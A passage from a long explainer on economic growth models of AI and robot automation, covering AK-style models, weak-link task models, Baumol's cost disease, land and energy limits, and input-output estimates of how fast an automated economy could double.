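Firms would want robots long before they were cheap enough for growth like that. In Trammell and Korinek's model, firms start building robots once capital per worker exceeds the cost of a robot times a/(1−a), where a is the capital share. If that share is one third, the threshold is half the cost of a robot. On Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, each American worker uses about $390,000 of capital, so a robot that could fully replace a worker would be worth building for up to about $780,000, ignoring differences in wear. A robot at that price would be a sound investment for the firm but would do little for national growth. Rising wages also push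 the break-even price up over time, so Trammell and Korinek expect full automation to become profitable eventually even if robots never get cheaper, provided that someone can build them.

### Better machines and automated research

Growth in the model has been steady so far because the machines have not improved. If A rises, so does the growth rate. Suppose A increases by 2 percent a year, because robots get cheaper or work faster, and the economy saves 20 percent of output. With a starting ratio of 2.5, output grows by 5 percent in the first year and by more than 11 percent a year after thirty years. Over those thirty years, output rises about tenfold.

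In Trammell and Korinek's survey, the most dependable route to faster growth is for machines to do all production. Growth then accelerates even if technology keeps improving at an ordinary pace. Automating research while people still do the production has a much less certain effect.

Each improvement in technology tends to take more research than the last. In the estimates that Trammell and Korinek use, 1 percent more research improves technology by about a third of a percent. If machines do all the research and technology improves by 1 percent, output also rises by 1 percent. That pays for 1 percent more research, which improves technology by only another third of a percent, so the effect shrinks with each round. In the long run, this feedback raises growth from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If the population grew by 1 percent a year, growth would rise from 0.33 to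 0.5 percent a year.

A large temporary boost could come before that. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI matched the brain's efficiency, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That computing capacity has been doubling every ten months. A burst of research on this scale might produce robots able to take over production, in which case the acceleration would last.

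Automating both production and research makes the loop much stronger, because higher output then pays for more workers as well as more researchers. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth accelerates whenever

r + d > 1

where r is the return to research, about 0.32 in their source, and d is the combined exponent on everything that an economy can build. The threshold for d is therefore 0.68, which means that doubling all the inputs an economy can build has to raise output by at least 60 percent. Today those inputs are mostly capital, with an exponent of about one third, which is too low. Robots that could do everything would raise d to nearly 1.

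In Davidson's reading of history, growth accelerated until about 1880 because a larger population produced more ideas, which in turn supported a larger population. Robots would also restore this loop, since more output would lead to more robots, which would produce more ideas. Davidson adds that standard models built to explain steady modern growth predict explosive growth once machines can replace people.

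*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes a different loop, in which machines learn from the data that production generates. In its model, accumulating either capital or data alone gives only finite growth, but each speeds up the other, and together they produce growth without limit. This loop seems to suit robots, which need experience of physical work, but a robot fleet has to be working before it can supply that experience. Trammell and Korinek raise the same difficulty for automated research, which may run short of information from the real economy however many virtual researchers there are.

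The most dramatic results come from assuming that computing research has unusually high returns. Trammell and Korinek estimate that a 1 percent increase in research on computer chips has raised chip efficiency by about 5 percent, assuming chipmakers gained nothing from research in other industries. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy that fully automates software research and 5 percent of research elsewhere. Their model reaches a singularity, the point where output becomes infinite, within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not change this if automation of the remaining tasks advances quickly enough.

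Other theories of research are less favourable. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so adding researchers may eventually stop helping. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this limit could matter much more once automation makes researchers abundant. If the limit is firm, automated research can raise growth only up to a ceiling. In other theories, companies invest in an innovation only if they expect to profit from it before a better one replaces it. Very rapid progress would shorten the time they have to profit and discourage investment, so automating research might not raise growth at all.

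These doubts apply less to automated production. Trammell and Korinek find that once machines could do all the work, growth would keep accelerating as long as no resource was in fixed supply, even if technology improved at a constant rate regardless of the number of researchers.

The researchers' confidence is moderate. Davidson gives the robot scenario more than a one-in-three chance of producing 30 percent growth, and puts the overall chance of such growth this century at more than 10 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu consider it about as likely as not, given AI that can do nearly everything. They find none of the nine objections they examine decisive, but they give four of them a 10 to 33 percent chance each of preventing explosive growth. These are regulation, inputs that cannot be increased, slow automation, and difficulty in making AI behave as intended. If each had a 20 percent chance and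 they were independent, the chance that none of the four would prevent explosive growth would be 41 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu think the objections are correlated, which makes that chance somewhat higher.

### Who pays for the machines

High saving rates have precedents. Erdil and Besiroglu note that Western countries have often saved 20 percent of output and that some East Asian countries have saved 40 percent. Going from 20 to 50 percent would immediately cut consumption by more than a third. In the AK example, though, growth would rise from 3 to 15 percent a year, and consumption would catch up with its old path in a little over four years.

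People might choose to save that much. With a capital-output ratio of 2.5, machines produce 40 percent of their own value each year, or 35 percent after wear. Trammell and Korinek use a standard theory of saving in which

growth of consumption = (return on saving − impatience) ÷ η

where η measures how reluctant people are to give up consumption now for more later. If impatience is 3 percent a year and η is 2, people choose a path on which consumption grows by 16 percent a year, which means saving slightly more than half of output. If η is 4, consumption grows by 8 percent and people save about a third. Either would comfortably exceed the fourfold pace. But nobody has observed how a whole country saves when it can earn 35 percent a year, and the answer depends heavily on η.

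Automation also changes who has income to save. Human workers help to finance the first robots, and they produce output without using machines that need replacing. Suppose machines and people are perfect substitutes, A is 0.4, everyone saves 20 percent of their income and the number of workers is constant. If machines produce half of output, the economy grows by 5.5 percent a year. As their share approaches 100 percent, growth falls towards 3 percent.

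If automation cuts wages quickly, it might reduce the saving that funds it. In Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, wages can fall even before machines can do everything, if automation outpaces the accumulation of capital. But people who live mainly on wages currently save a smaller share of their income than people who live on capital, so a shift towards capital income could raise total saving. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell expects advanced robots and AI to make such a shift more lasting, because accumulating capital would no longer correct the inequality it creates.

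Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, work out when automation can continue without workers' savings. They divide income among human workers, the owners of ordinary capital and the owners of "artificial labour", meaning machines and software that do human work. Breakaway occurs when

saving from capital and artificial labour ≥ the investment that continued automation needs

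The investment has to replace worn-out capital and artificial labour, keep up the AI that helps human workers, and automate further tasks.

Suppose ordinary capital earns a third of all income, artificial labour earns another third, and their owners save 30 percent of this income, or 20 percent of output. If replacing worn-out machines takes 12.5 percent of output and extending automation takes another 5 percent, the condition holds with 2.5 percent to spare. Early in the process, when artificial labour earns perhaps 7 percent of income, the owners save only 12 percent of output, which would not cover replacement.

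Once reached, breakaway lasts only if each further step of automation brings in enough extra saving to pay for the higher cost of the next one. In Edhan and Hellman's main example, automating a fixed share of all tasks each year costs five times as much when 90 percent of tasks are already automated as when 50 percent are. The cost need not rise like this if automation slows near the end.

Breakaway does not imply fast growth. Edhan and Hellman show that the breakaway condition can hold even where further automation lowers output, which happens when the machines are less productive than the people they replace. Income then moves from workers to machine owners, whose extra saving can outweigh the lost output. The condition therefore helps to identify when a robot boom could finance itself, but not how fast productivity would rise.

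### Land and energy

Robots cannot build land, and if production needs it, output is no longer proportional to capital. Trammell and Korinek include land by giving it a fixed share of income. With machines doing all the work, they find that long-run growth is

growth = TFP growth ÷ land's share of income

Natural resources currently earn less than 5 percent of income. If machines replaced all labour and natural resources earned 5 percent of income, TFP growth of 1 percent a year would support long-run growth of 20 percent a year. In today's economy, where labour is scarce and capital earns a third of income, the same TFP growth supports only 1.5 percent. By this estimate, limited natural resources would prevent growth from accelerating for ever but still allow it to rise more than tenfold.

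Growth would accelerate slowly, though. If the economy starts with a capital-output ratio of 2.5, saves 20 percent of its output and loses 5 percent of its capital a year, growth begins at just under 4 percent and reaches only about 6 percent after thirty years. Complete automation would thus roughly quadruple output over the first thirty years, but the tenfold acceleration would take more than a century. Cheaper robots or higher saving would bring it forward.

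Land's share might also rise. If it reached 20 percent, TFP growth of 1 percent would support long-run growth of only 5 percent. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) examines an economy where automated goods become cheap while land, good locations and energy connections stay scarce. Rents on the scarce things rise when people spend less in total on automated goods, because they have more money left to compete for everything else. Trammell and Korinek accept that if land is hard enough to replace, its share approaches 100 percent and output stops growing, but they do not expect this in the foreseeable future.

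Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that physical limits would allow output to rise at least a hundredfold without any gain in efficiency. They estimate that towns and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the earth. A hundredfold rise in output would take about eighteen years at 30 percent growth a year, compared with a century if output quadrupled every thirty years.

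Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, stress how quickly exponential growth uses up large reserves. They consider the possibility that AI raises the growth of electricity use from 3 to 15 percent a year, a rate at which use increases a thousandfold in about fifty years. Energy limits are therefore a reason to expect a productivity explosion to end within decades, but a weak reason to think it cannot start. The speed at which people can build power stations, mines and grid connections is a more immediate constraint than the amount of sunlight.

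### How well machines must replace people

If the elasticity of substitution between machines and people were above 1, a shortage of workers would not cap output. Davidson takes this to mean that some amount of capital, perhaps a very large amount, can completely replace any worker. However, so much capital would be expensive to maintain.

Suppose again that machines and people start out equally important. With an elasticity of 2, a hundredfold increase in machines raises output about thirtyfold, so output per machine falls by 70 percent. Adding more machines pushes it down further, towards a quarter of its starting level. A capital-output ratio that began at 2.5 would approach 10, and the economy would have to save half its output just to replace worn-out machines. At any lower saving rate, growth from adding machines would eventually stop. With perfect substitution, the ratio would approach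 5, and saving more than 25 percent of output would keep growth going.

For this reason, Trammell and Korinek predict rapid growth only if A is not very low. Robots that could do every job, but badly or at great cost, would meet the definition of full automation without causing explosive growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites a far more favourable scenario, in which capital and labour become perfect substitutes and growth settles at 18 percent a year. With a saving rate of 20 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, that growth rate requires a capital-output ratio below 0.9.

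A less demanding possibility is that robots replace people only in making machines. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy where robots build robots and all other capital goods, while consumer goods and services still need people. Capital could then grow quickly without more workers. If consumer production follows a Cobb-Douglas formula with a capital share of one third, consumption grows a third as fast as capital. Capital would therefore have to grow by about 14 percent a year for consumption to reach the fourfold pace, which means investing almost half of output at a capital-output ratio of 2.5. The result also depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in consumer production being exactly 1. At any lower value, the shortage of people would again hold consumption back.

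Neither kind of substitution has appeared in national data. Trammell and Korinek report that updating Nordhaus's tests to 2025 leaves his conclusions unchanged. They also report that work in progress on the supply chains for robots and computer equipment has found little sign of the capital-goods boom that the second kind would involve.

All of these models also assume that machines can take over every essential task. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), if even one essential physical task cannot be automated at any cost, human labour remains necessary, however much computing power there is. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that such weak links can restrain a growth explosion.

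## Growth models in which a few human tasks limit the gain

A 2019 model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made weak links central to this debate. They assumed that automation advances at a given pace and that machines and people never get better at any task. They found that the tasks left to people could hold growth back, but that growth could still explode if AI did all the work in production and research. Charles Jones and Tonetti extend this model with machines that improve over time, and use American data since 1950 to estimate how much growth automation has caused. Their paper is still a draft, and the figures here come from the March 2026 version, which differs in places from the January one.

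### When a machine takes over a task

In the model, an economy produces output by completing a fixed set of tasks, all of them essential. Leaving out the weights that make some tasks more important than others, output is

Y = Z × (X₁^((σ−1)/σ) + X₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here X₁, X₂ and so on are the amounts of each task completed, Z covers general improvements such as better product quality, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. When σ is below 1, tasks are complements, so total output stays finite even if some tasks are completed in unlimited amounts.

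Within a single task, machines and people are perfect substitutes:

amount of task completed = m × machines + p × hours of human work

where m and p are the amounts that one machine and one hour of human work can complete. A firm gives the task to machines when

m ÷ rental price of a machine ≥ p ÷ wage

Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour and packs 60 boxes, at a cost of 50 cents a box. A robot that rents for $20 an hour and packs 30 boxes costs 67 cents a box, so the firm keeps the worker. Once the robot can pack 40 boxes an hour, the costs are equal and the firm is ready to switch. A rise in the worker's wage to $40 would also have made the costs equal, without any improvement in the robot.

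The firm saves nothing when it first switches to the robot, because both methods cost 50 cents a box. It saves money later if the robot keeps improving faster than the worker would have. When the robot packs 80 boxes an hour, each box costs 25 cents. Jones and Tonetti therefore find that automating a task does not itself raise total factor productivity (TFP). Automation helps by moving the task to a machine that keeps improving.

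### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti split TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus general improvements. By one estimate, machines in American private business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people between 1950 and 2023. With a capital share of 35 percent, that difference contributed about 1.3 points a year to TFP growth. TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year, so the baseline was slightly below zero.

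In the model, people have hardly improved in seventy years. That measure leaves out gains from education, which the official TFP statistics already exclude, and gains from better tools, which count as improvements in the machines. Jones and Tonetti doubt that a graduate without a computer is much better at inverting a matrix today than in 1950.

They then calculate what would have happened if machines had improved as quickly as they did but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. At least 87 percent of TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. Machines would have become so cheap at their old tasks that almost all spending would have gone to the tasks still done by people, and capital's share of income in 2023 would have been close to zero instead of the actual 42 percent. In the same calculation for single industries, starting in 1987, half or more of TFP growth disappears in retail,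 software and car manufacturing, and a fifth disappears in computers.

This suggests that getting robots to do new kinds of work matters more than improving them at work they already do. Doubling a welding robot's speed adds little to national productivity if welding is already cheap. A robot that can take over care work or electrical repairs would start a long series of productivity gains in a part of the economy that has had few.

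The least reliable number in the calculation is the pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate what fraction of each one machines did in different decades. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, and each year they took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did. If the true pace was half that, the estimated lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and most of the conclusion about past growth no longer holds. In their January draft, which put the lead at 5 points or more, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results.

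They also have to assume that firms tend to automate the tasks that use the most human labour. They base this on Moravec's paradox, the observation by the robotics researcher Hans Moravec that machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as arithmetic and chess, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking. People find walking easy because human balance, vision and dexterity evolved over millions of years, whereas the ability to play chess was never selected for.

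### What free labour would add

To show how weak links work, Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks, so that the economy could have as much of them as it wanted at no cost. In the formula for output, σ below 1 makes the exponent on each task negative, so the term for an unlimited task shrinks to zero and only the other tasks limit production. If the free tasks originally accounted for a share s of all costs, output rises by the factor

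(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of GDP. With σ at 0.3, free and unlimited software would raise output by 0.9 percent. If cognitive work earns half of all labour income, it makes up a third of GDP, and making it free would raise output by about 19 percent. Physical labour makes up another third. The table extends the calculation to physical labour, and to an economy where tasks that machines cannot do account for only 5 percent of costs.

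| Tasks that become free | Output multiple, σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work, one third of GDP | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| All human work, two thirds of GDP | 1.3 | 1.6 | 3 |
| Tasks worth 95 percent of GDP | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 |
| Share of GDP needed for a fourfold rise | 99.6 percent | 96 percent | 75 percent |

With σ at 0.3, output rises less than fourfold even if machines do the work in 95 percent of the economy for free. The table also shows that automating physical labour raises output by 35 percent if cognitive work is already free, compared with 19 percent if robots come first. The gain is larger when physical labour comes second because each automated task removes one of the limits on the rest.

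All the results in the table depend heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3 partly because studies of substitution between capital and labour usually find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and the elasticity between tasks should be lower because those studies also count firms that respond to higher wages by automating new tasks, which makes substitution look easier. They also cite the fall in computers' share of income in private business from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even as computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen.

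*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, uses a σ of 0.5 and reports that estimates range from below 1 to above 1. Charles Jones co-wrote both papers, so even he has no settled value. In his illustration cited by Conversable Economist, replacing half of the economy's inputs raises GDP by 19 percent, which fits a σ of 0.2. With a σ of 0.75, free cognitive work alone would raise output 3.4-fold.

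### What the formula leaves out

These are one-time gains, calculated before anyone reinvests the extra output. The formula also holds the amount of every other task constant, as if displaced workers stayed idle instead of changing jobs. Both simplifications understate the eventual gains.

Suppose that half of all workers do cognitive work, that machines take it over at no cost, and that everyone displaced moves into physical work and does it as well as the people already there. With σ at 0.3, output rises by 48 percent, compared with 19 percent if the displaced workers don't move. If the economy then adds enough capital to keep pace with output, output reaches 2.7 times its original level. With σ at 0.5, output rises by 50 percent if the displaced workers don't move and doubles if they do. Once capital has also caught up, free cognitive work could by itself eventually quadruple output.

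The difference is even larger when only the last 5 percent of tasks still need people. If all workers could move into those tasks, about 13 times as many people would do that work, and output would rise nearly 50-fold instead of 3.6-fold. The 50-fold rise is an upper limit, because no country could retrain everybody as an electrician or a kindergarten teacher. But it suggests that the formula describes the first few years after a sudden advance better than the thirty years that follow.

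In Korinek and colleagues' most extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed by 2030 because retraining is slow. A software engineer, for example, cannot quickly become an electrician.

If robots also took over all physical work, people would have no human tasks left to move into. Capital would then be the only remaining limit, and because robots could build more of it, the economy would behave like the AK model. Output would keep growing beyond the 1.6-fold gain from free human labour.

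### How quickly machines would have to take over

Jones and Tonetti's equations also imply a simple relation between the pace of automation and growth. As long as capital's share of income stays constant,

growth of output per worker = baseline + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)

The automation rate is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Growth depends on this rate because the same number of people concentrate on fewer tasks and complete more of each. With σ at 0.3, a baseline of −0.1 percent and the historical automation rate of 1.7 percent, the model gives growth of 2.3 percent a year, close to the actual figure.

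For productivity to rise fourfold in thirty years, the economy would have to automate about 3.4 percent of its remaining tasks each year, twice the historical rate. If people did 19 percent of tasks at the start, they would do 7 percent after thirty years, compared with 11 percent at the historical rate. Jones and Tonetti estimate that between 1987 and 2017 the software industry automated 3.2 percent of its remaining tasks a year and the computer industry 4.2 percent, so the whole economy would have to automate roughly as fast as those two industries did.

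That requirement is much easier to meet than making 96 percent of the economy free. It still requires many robots, because much of the remaining human work is physical. It also requires enough investment and machine improvement to keep capital's share from falling.

### Baumol's cost disease

An industry that improves quickly tends to lose influence on national growth. The economist William Baumol explained why in the 1960s with the example of live music. A string quartet needs the same number of players and minutes as it did two centuries ago, but the players' pay has to keep up with what they could earn elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive compared with factory goods. If people keep buying them anyway, a growing share of spending goes to activities where productivity hardly rises. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

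Suppose robots make half of what an economy buys, and productivity in that half grows by 10 percent a year, while productivity in the other half, perhaps care and teaching, does not grow. National productivity grows by 5 percent a year at first, which is above the fourfold pace. If σ is 0.3 and workers can change jobs freely, the robot-made share of spending falls to 21 percent after twenty years and 12 percent after thirty, when national productivity is growing by only 1.2 percent a year. Over the thirty years, productivity rises 17-fold in the robot industries but only 2.2-fold nationally. The quantity of robot-made goods rises about fourfold, so a measure of physical output would rise much more than GDP.

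Computing is the most familiar case. Jones notes that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Growth has stayed fairly steady because automation counteracts Baumol's cost disease. Better machines reduce capital's share of income by making automated tasks cheaper, while automating more tasks raises it. In 2024 Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu showed that these two effects can balance, producing steady growth long before automation is complete.

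Jones and Tonetti find that if automation stopped for good at 95 percent of tasks, growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining 5 percent, which they put at about 0.5 percent a year. New automation would no longer offset the drag from these slowly improving tasks. Income would by then be much higher than it is today.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Machines improve because people invent things, but each improvement tends to take more research than the last. Economists call this falling research productivity. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, the growth rate of ideas is proportional to

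research spending ÷ (stock of ideas)³

Each time the stock of ideas doubles, research spending has to rise eightfold to keep ideas growing at the same rate. Research therefore has to keep growing to sustain progress. A single permanent increase speeds up progress for a while and leaves the economy richer, but the growth rate gradually returns to where it was.

Korinek and colleagues illustrate how slowly extra research spending adds to the stock of ideas. In their extreme scenario, AI makes the economy 32 percent larger by 2030, and research spending rises in proportion. That would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10 percent, but the increase by 2030 is only 0.6 percent. Physical tasks also limit research in their model, as when a chemist's software proposes compounds faster than the laboratory can make them. Robots that could run experiments would ease this limit, but the scenarios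 leave them out. They consider their figures for innovation a likely lower bound because the figures omit some of the feedback between research and automation.

### Simulations of the coming decades

Jones and Tonetti combine all of this in a simulated economy that starts in 2020. Ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They run the simulation with two rates of machine improvement. The first is the American average since 1950, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. The second applies the computer industry's historical gap of 9.5 points to the whole economy.

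If history continues, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent, or about 2.5 times its 2020 level. A fourfold rise every thirty years would bring it to more than six times its 2020 level. In the January draft, the gain by 2060 was 19 percent, and Jones's slides from May 2026 show slightly faster growth than the March version.

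Jones and Tonetti compare a future in which machines eventually do every task with one in which people keep 3 percent of tasks forever. Income follows almost identical paths in both for the first 75 years. After that, growth explodes in the first case and falls toward 0.5 percent in the second.

If the whole economy improves like computers, growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income per person quadruples in a little over twenty years and becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones's slides show faster growth on this path too, at 13 percent in 2040. Jones and Tonetti call the explosion slow because it takes forty years even under such extreme assumptions, but it is very fast compared with a fourfold rise in thirty years.

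The simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent a year, but actual American productivity growth since late 2019 has stayed close to its long-run average of 2.2 percent. Machines could still begin to improve at the simulated rate across the economy, but the simulation's dates would be later.

Whether growth eventually explodes depends on a measure of feedback that Jones and Tonetti call Φ (phi). It reflects how strongly new ideas raise output and how strongly extra output produces more ideas. If Φ is below 1, growth settles at a steady rate, and if it is above 1, growth keeps accelerating. They calculate 0.95 for the historical case and 2.06 for the computer case, and give a rough formula:

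Φ ≈ (human improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth of total output

With human improvement of 0.5 percent, an automation rate of 1.7 percent and output growth of 3 percent, the formula gives a Φ of 0.98. An automation rate of 1.8 percent would push Φ above 1. That difference is far smaller than the likely error in ChatGPT's estimates, and in the January draft Φ was above 1 in the historical case. We therefore cannot tell from the simulations whether growth will eventually explode. The slow start is more robust, because a Φ slightly above or below 1 changes little for decades.

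Korinek and colleagues get much faster growth from a model that still has weak links. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP growth reaches 15 percent that year without any advance in robotics. They do not assign this scenario a probability. Growth can get that high because a large one-time gain arrives within two or three years. It would fall again as the cognitive work left to automate ran out, unless robots could by then extend the gain to physical work.

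### Objections to the weak-link models

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, replies that the January draft's model contains nothing specific to AI and that a growth economist would have recognised all its parts ten years ago. Coey accepts the model as an account of past automation but doubts that the past forty years are a good guide to machines whose abilities have changed so much in the past three to five years.

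One of Coey's suggestions concerns the direction of research. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, each new idea improves machines at every task in fixed proportions, so research cannot focus on the tasks that hold the economy back. Real companies have strong reasons to focus on those tasks, because scarce tasks pay best. AI could strengthen this incentive. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, cognitive workers' wages in 2030 are 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI, while wages in all other occupations are 34 percent higher. By Jones and Tonetti's rule for when machines take over, a robot could then cost a third more and still replace a manual worker. Progress in AI would thus bring forward the use of robots even if robots did not improve. For physical work, this incentive seems to be the simulations' most important omission, though money cannot guarantee that a hard engineering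 problem gets solved.

Coey also proposes adding digital workers, a stock of AI labour that grows with investment and can do the same tasks as people:

amount of task completed = m × machines + p × human work + d × digital work

This would remove the shortage of labour wherever d, the productivity of digital workers, is high enough. For physical tasks, d is zero until a robot can do the work, so until then digital workers remove the shortage only in cognitive tasks.

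Coey also argues that AI may help scientists search old research and choose better experiments, which would slow the fall in research productivity. AI may also improve itself, which the model cannot represent because it treats all ideas alike. Finally, the model assumes that either a person or a machine does a whole task, but they often share it. If a lifting robot lets one nurse care for twice as many patients, nursing becomes less of a weak link even though it hasn't been automated. Coey has not built a model with these features and concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model", so the size of their effect is unknown.

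The blogger at Bayesian Investor accepts much of the theory but disputes the speed, expecting growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The blogger attributes nearly all of the disagreement with Jones to when robots will be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person, and expects this around 2030. Jones and Tonetti think some tasks are likely to need people for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night.

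On this view, σ stops mattering once no human task limits output. That holds for a shortage of workers, but the same σ would then determine how much a shortage of energy or materials held back output, and the blog's author expects energy to become a limit. The author also notes that the data behind the simulations end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI.

The case for such early robots rests mainly on an analogy. AI has learned to complete longer and longer computer tasks, and the author argues that the same will happen with physical tasks, since robot software can now learn and mostly needs more computing power and data. Moravec's paradox is a reason for caution, because it implies that progress on computer tasks is a poor guide to progress on physical ones.

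The blog's author also accepts that jobs such as dementia care may be hard to automate, but considers them unnecessary for expanding industry. That may be true, but these jobs would still count in productivity statistics, and Baumol's cost disease implies that they would take up a growing share of people's spending.

### A 92-year delay for physical work

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* makes the opposite case with a numerical example in which Moravec's paradox delays physical automation for most of a century. The paper, by Marc Bara, starts from a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which AI can do any task given enough computing power. Bara then assumes that replacing one hour of human physical work takes 10^21 computer operations, ten million times the 10^14 needed to replace an hour of cognitive work.

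The example has 10^9 hours of human work a year, so replacing that much physical work takes 10^30 operations a year. Bara starts the world's computing power at 10^22 operations a year and increases it by 22 percent annually. Cognitive work becomes automatable after 11.5 years, and physical work after 92.

The starting value is far too low. One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, or 3 × 10^22 in a year at full speed. Chips spend some of their time below full speed, so the example gives the entire world roughly the computing power of a single chip. The error seems to come from confusing units. Bara's introduction estimates global AI capacity at about 10^22 operations per second, but the example uses the same number per year. A year has about 32 million seconds, so the correct starting value is 3 × 10^29 operations per year. This correction alone reduces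 the delay for physical work from 92 years to about 6.

The six-year forecast is also unreliable because other inputs are doubtful. Only about 500,000 full-time employees would work 10^9 hours in a year. With a thousand times as many hours, which is closer to the scale of the world's physical work, the delay would be about 40 years. But AI computing capacity has recently been doubling every ten months, much faster than 22 percent a year, and at that pace the delay would fall from 40 years to about 10. The assumed cost of physical work is also near the top of the range that Bara quotes. At the bottom of that range, the delay would fall further, from 10 years to about three.

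Plausible inputs can therefore produce almost any delay from a few years to several decades, so the example is little help in predicting when robots will be able to do physical work. It also leaves out the cost of the robots' bodies, motors and hands, which may matter more than computing.

Even if the 92-year delay were right, output would still grow rapidly in Bara's example. Bara combines cognitive and physical work in a Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights, so σ is 1. Once machines do the cognitive work, output grows about half as fast as computing power, or roughly 10 percent a year, even though people still do all the physical work. With equal weights but a σ of 0.3, unlimited cognitive work would raise output by only 35 percent in total.

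## Calculations of how fast robots and factories could multiply

Growth models usually treat capital as a single quantity. A more detailed approach is to work out what mines, power stations and factories need from one another, and how quickly they could together build a copy of themselves. Binder uses this approach to estimate that a fully automated economy could double roughly every year. Binder assumes that AI able to do all human cognitive work at a competitive cost already exists, but assumes no other new technology.

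Even if AI can do cognitive work, a separate argument is needed to show that it can do physical work. Binder reasons that a system able to do every remote job must already have mastered spatial reasoning and real-time control, so it could also operate a robot. He adds that hardware is not the obstacle, because people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. That example shows that machines can do skilled work when a person directs them. It is less certain that AI can replace the person, and Moravec's paradox is a reason for doubt.

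### An economy with two industries

An input-output table lists what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy described this way could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

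Suppose an economy has two industries, steel and machine-building, and robots do all the work for free. Each machine in the steel industry makes 10 tonnes of steel a year. Each machine in the machine-building industry makes one new machine a year, using 10 tonnes of steel. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

If the economy has 100 machines, it grows fastest by putting 50 in each industry, because putting more in steel would waste steel and putting fewer there would leave the machine-builders short of it. The steel industry then makes 500 tonnes, enough for 50 new machines. Ten old machines wear out, so the total rises to 140, a 40 percent increase. The economy can grow at this rate every year by dividing its machines equally.

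The same accounting works for any number of goods. For each good,

output = amount used up in production + replacement of worn-out capital + g × capital in use

where g is the growth rate. Von Neumann's maximum is the value of g at which these equations hold for all goods at once, with nothing left over for people to consume.

The maximum growth rate is lower if building robots also takes steel and machine time. If each machine needs a robot operator that takes a tenth as much of both to build as the machine does, the maximum falls from 40 to 35 percent. If the robot takes as much as the machine, the maximum falls to 15 percent.

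Growth also depends on the starting mix of industries. An economy with 80 machines in steel and 20 in machine-building can make only 20 new ones in the first year, so it grows by 10 percent. If it puts new machines where they are most useful, growth rises to about 25 percent in the second year and 40 percent in the third.

### Binder's estimate for the United States

Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), uses US tables for 2017, the most recent detailed set. It keeps 398 of their 402 industries and adds two more, for robots and computing. It combines the tables with data on each industry's buildings and equipment and how fast they wear out. A robot body costs $30,000 in the central case and replaces about four full-time workers, because it works almost around the clock.

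The table converts Binder's growth rates into doubling times. Each row adds one more obstacle. The three columns assume that factories run their current hours, run around the clock except for normal maintenance, or never stop.

| Obstacles included | Current hours | Around the clock | Never stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with free labour | 14 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 15 months | 11 months | 7 months |
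| Twice the capital needed for mining and fuel | 16 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| Construction and delivery delays | 18 months | 14 months | 9 months |
| People consume part of the output | 36 months | 26 months | 15 months |

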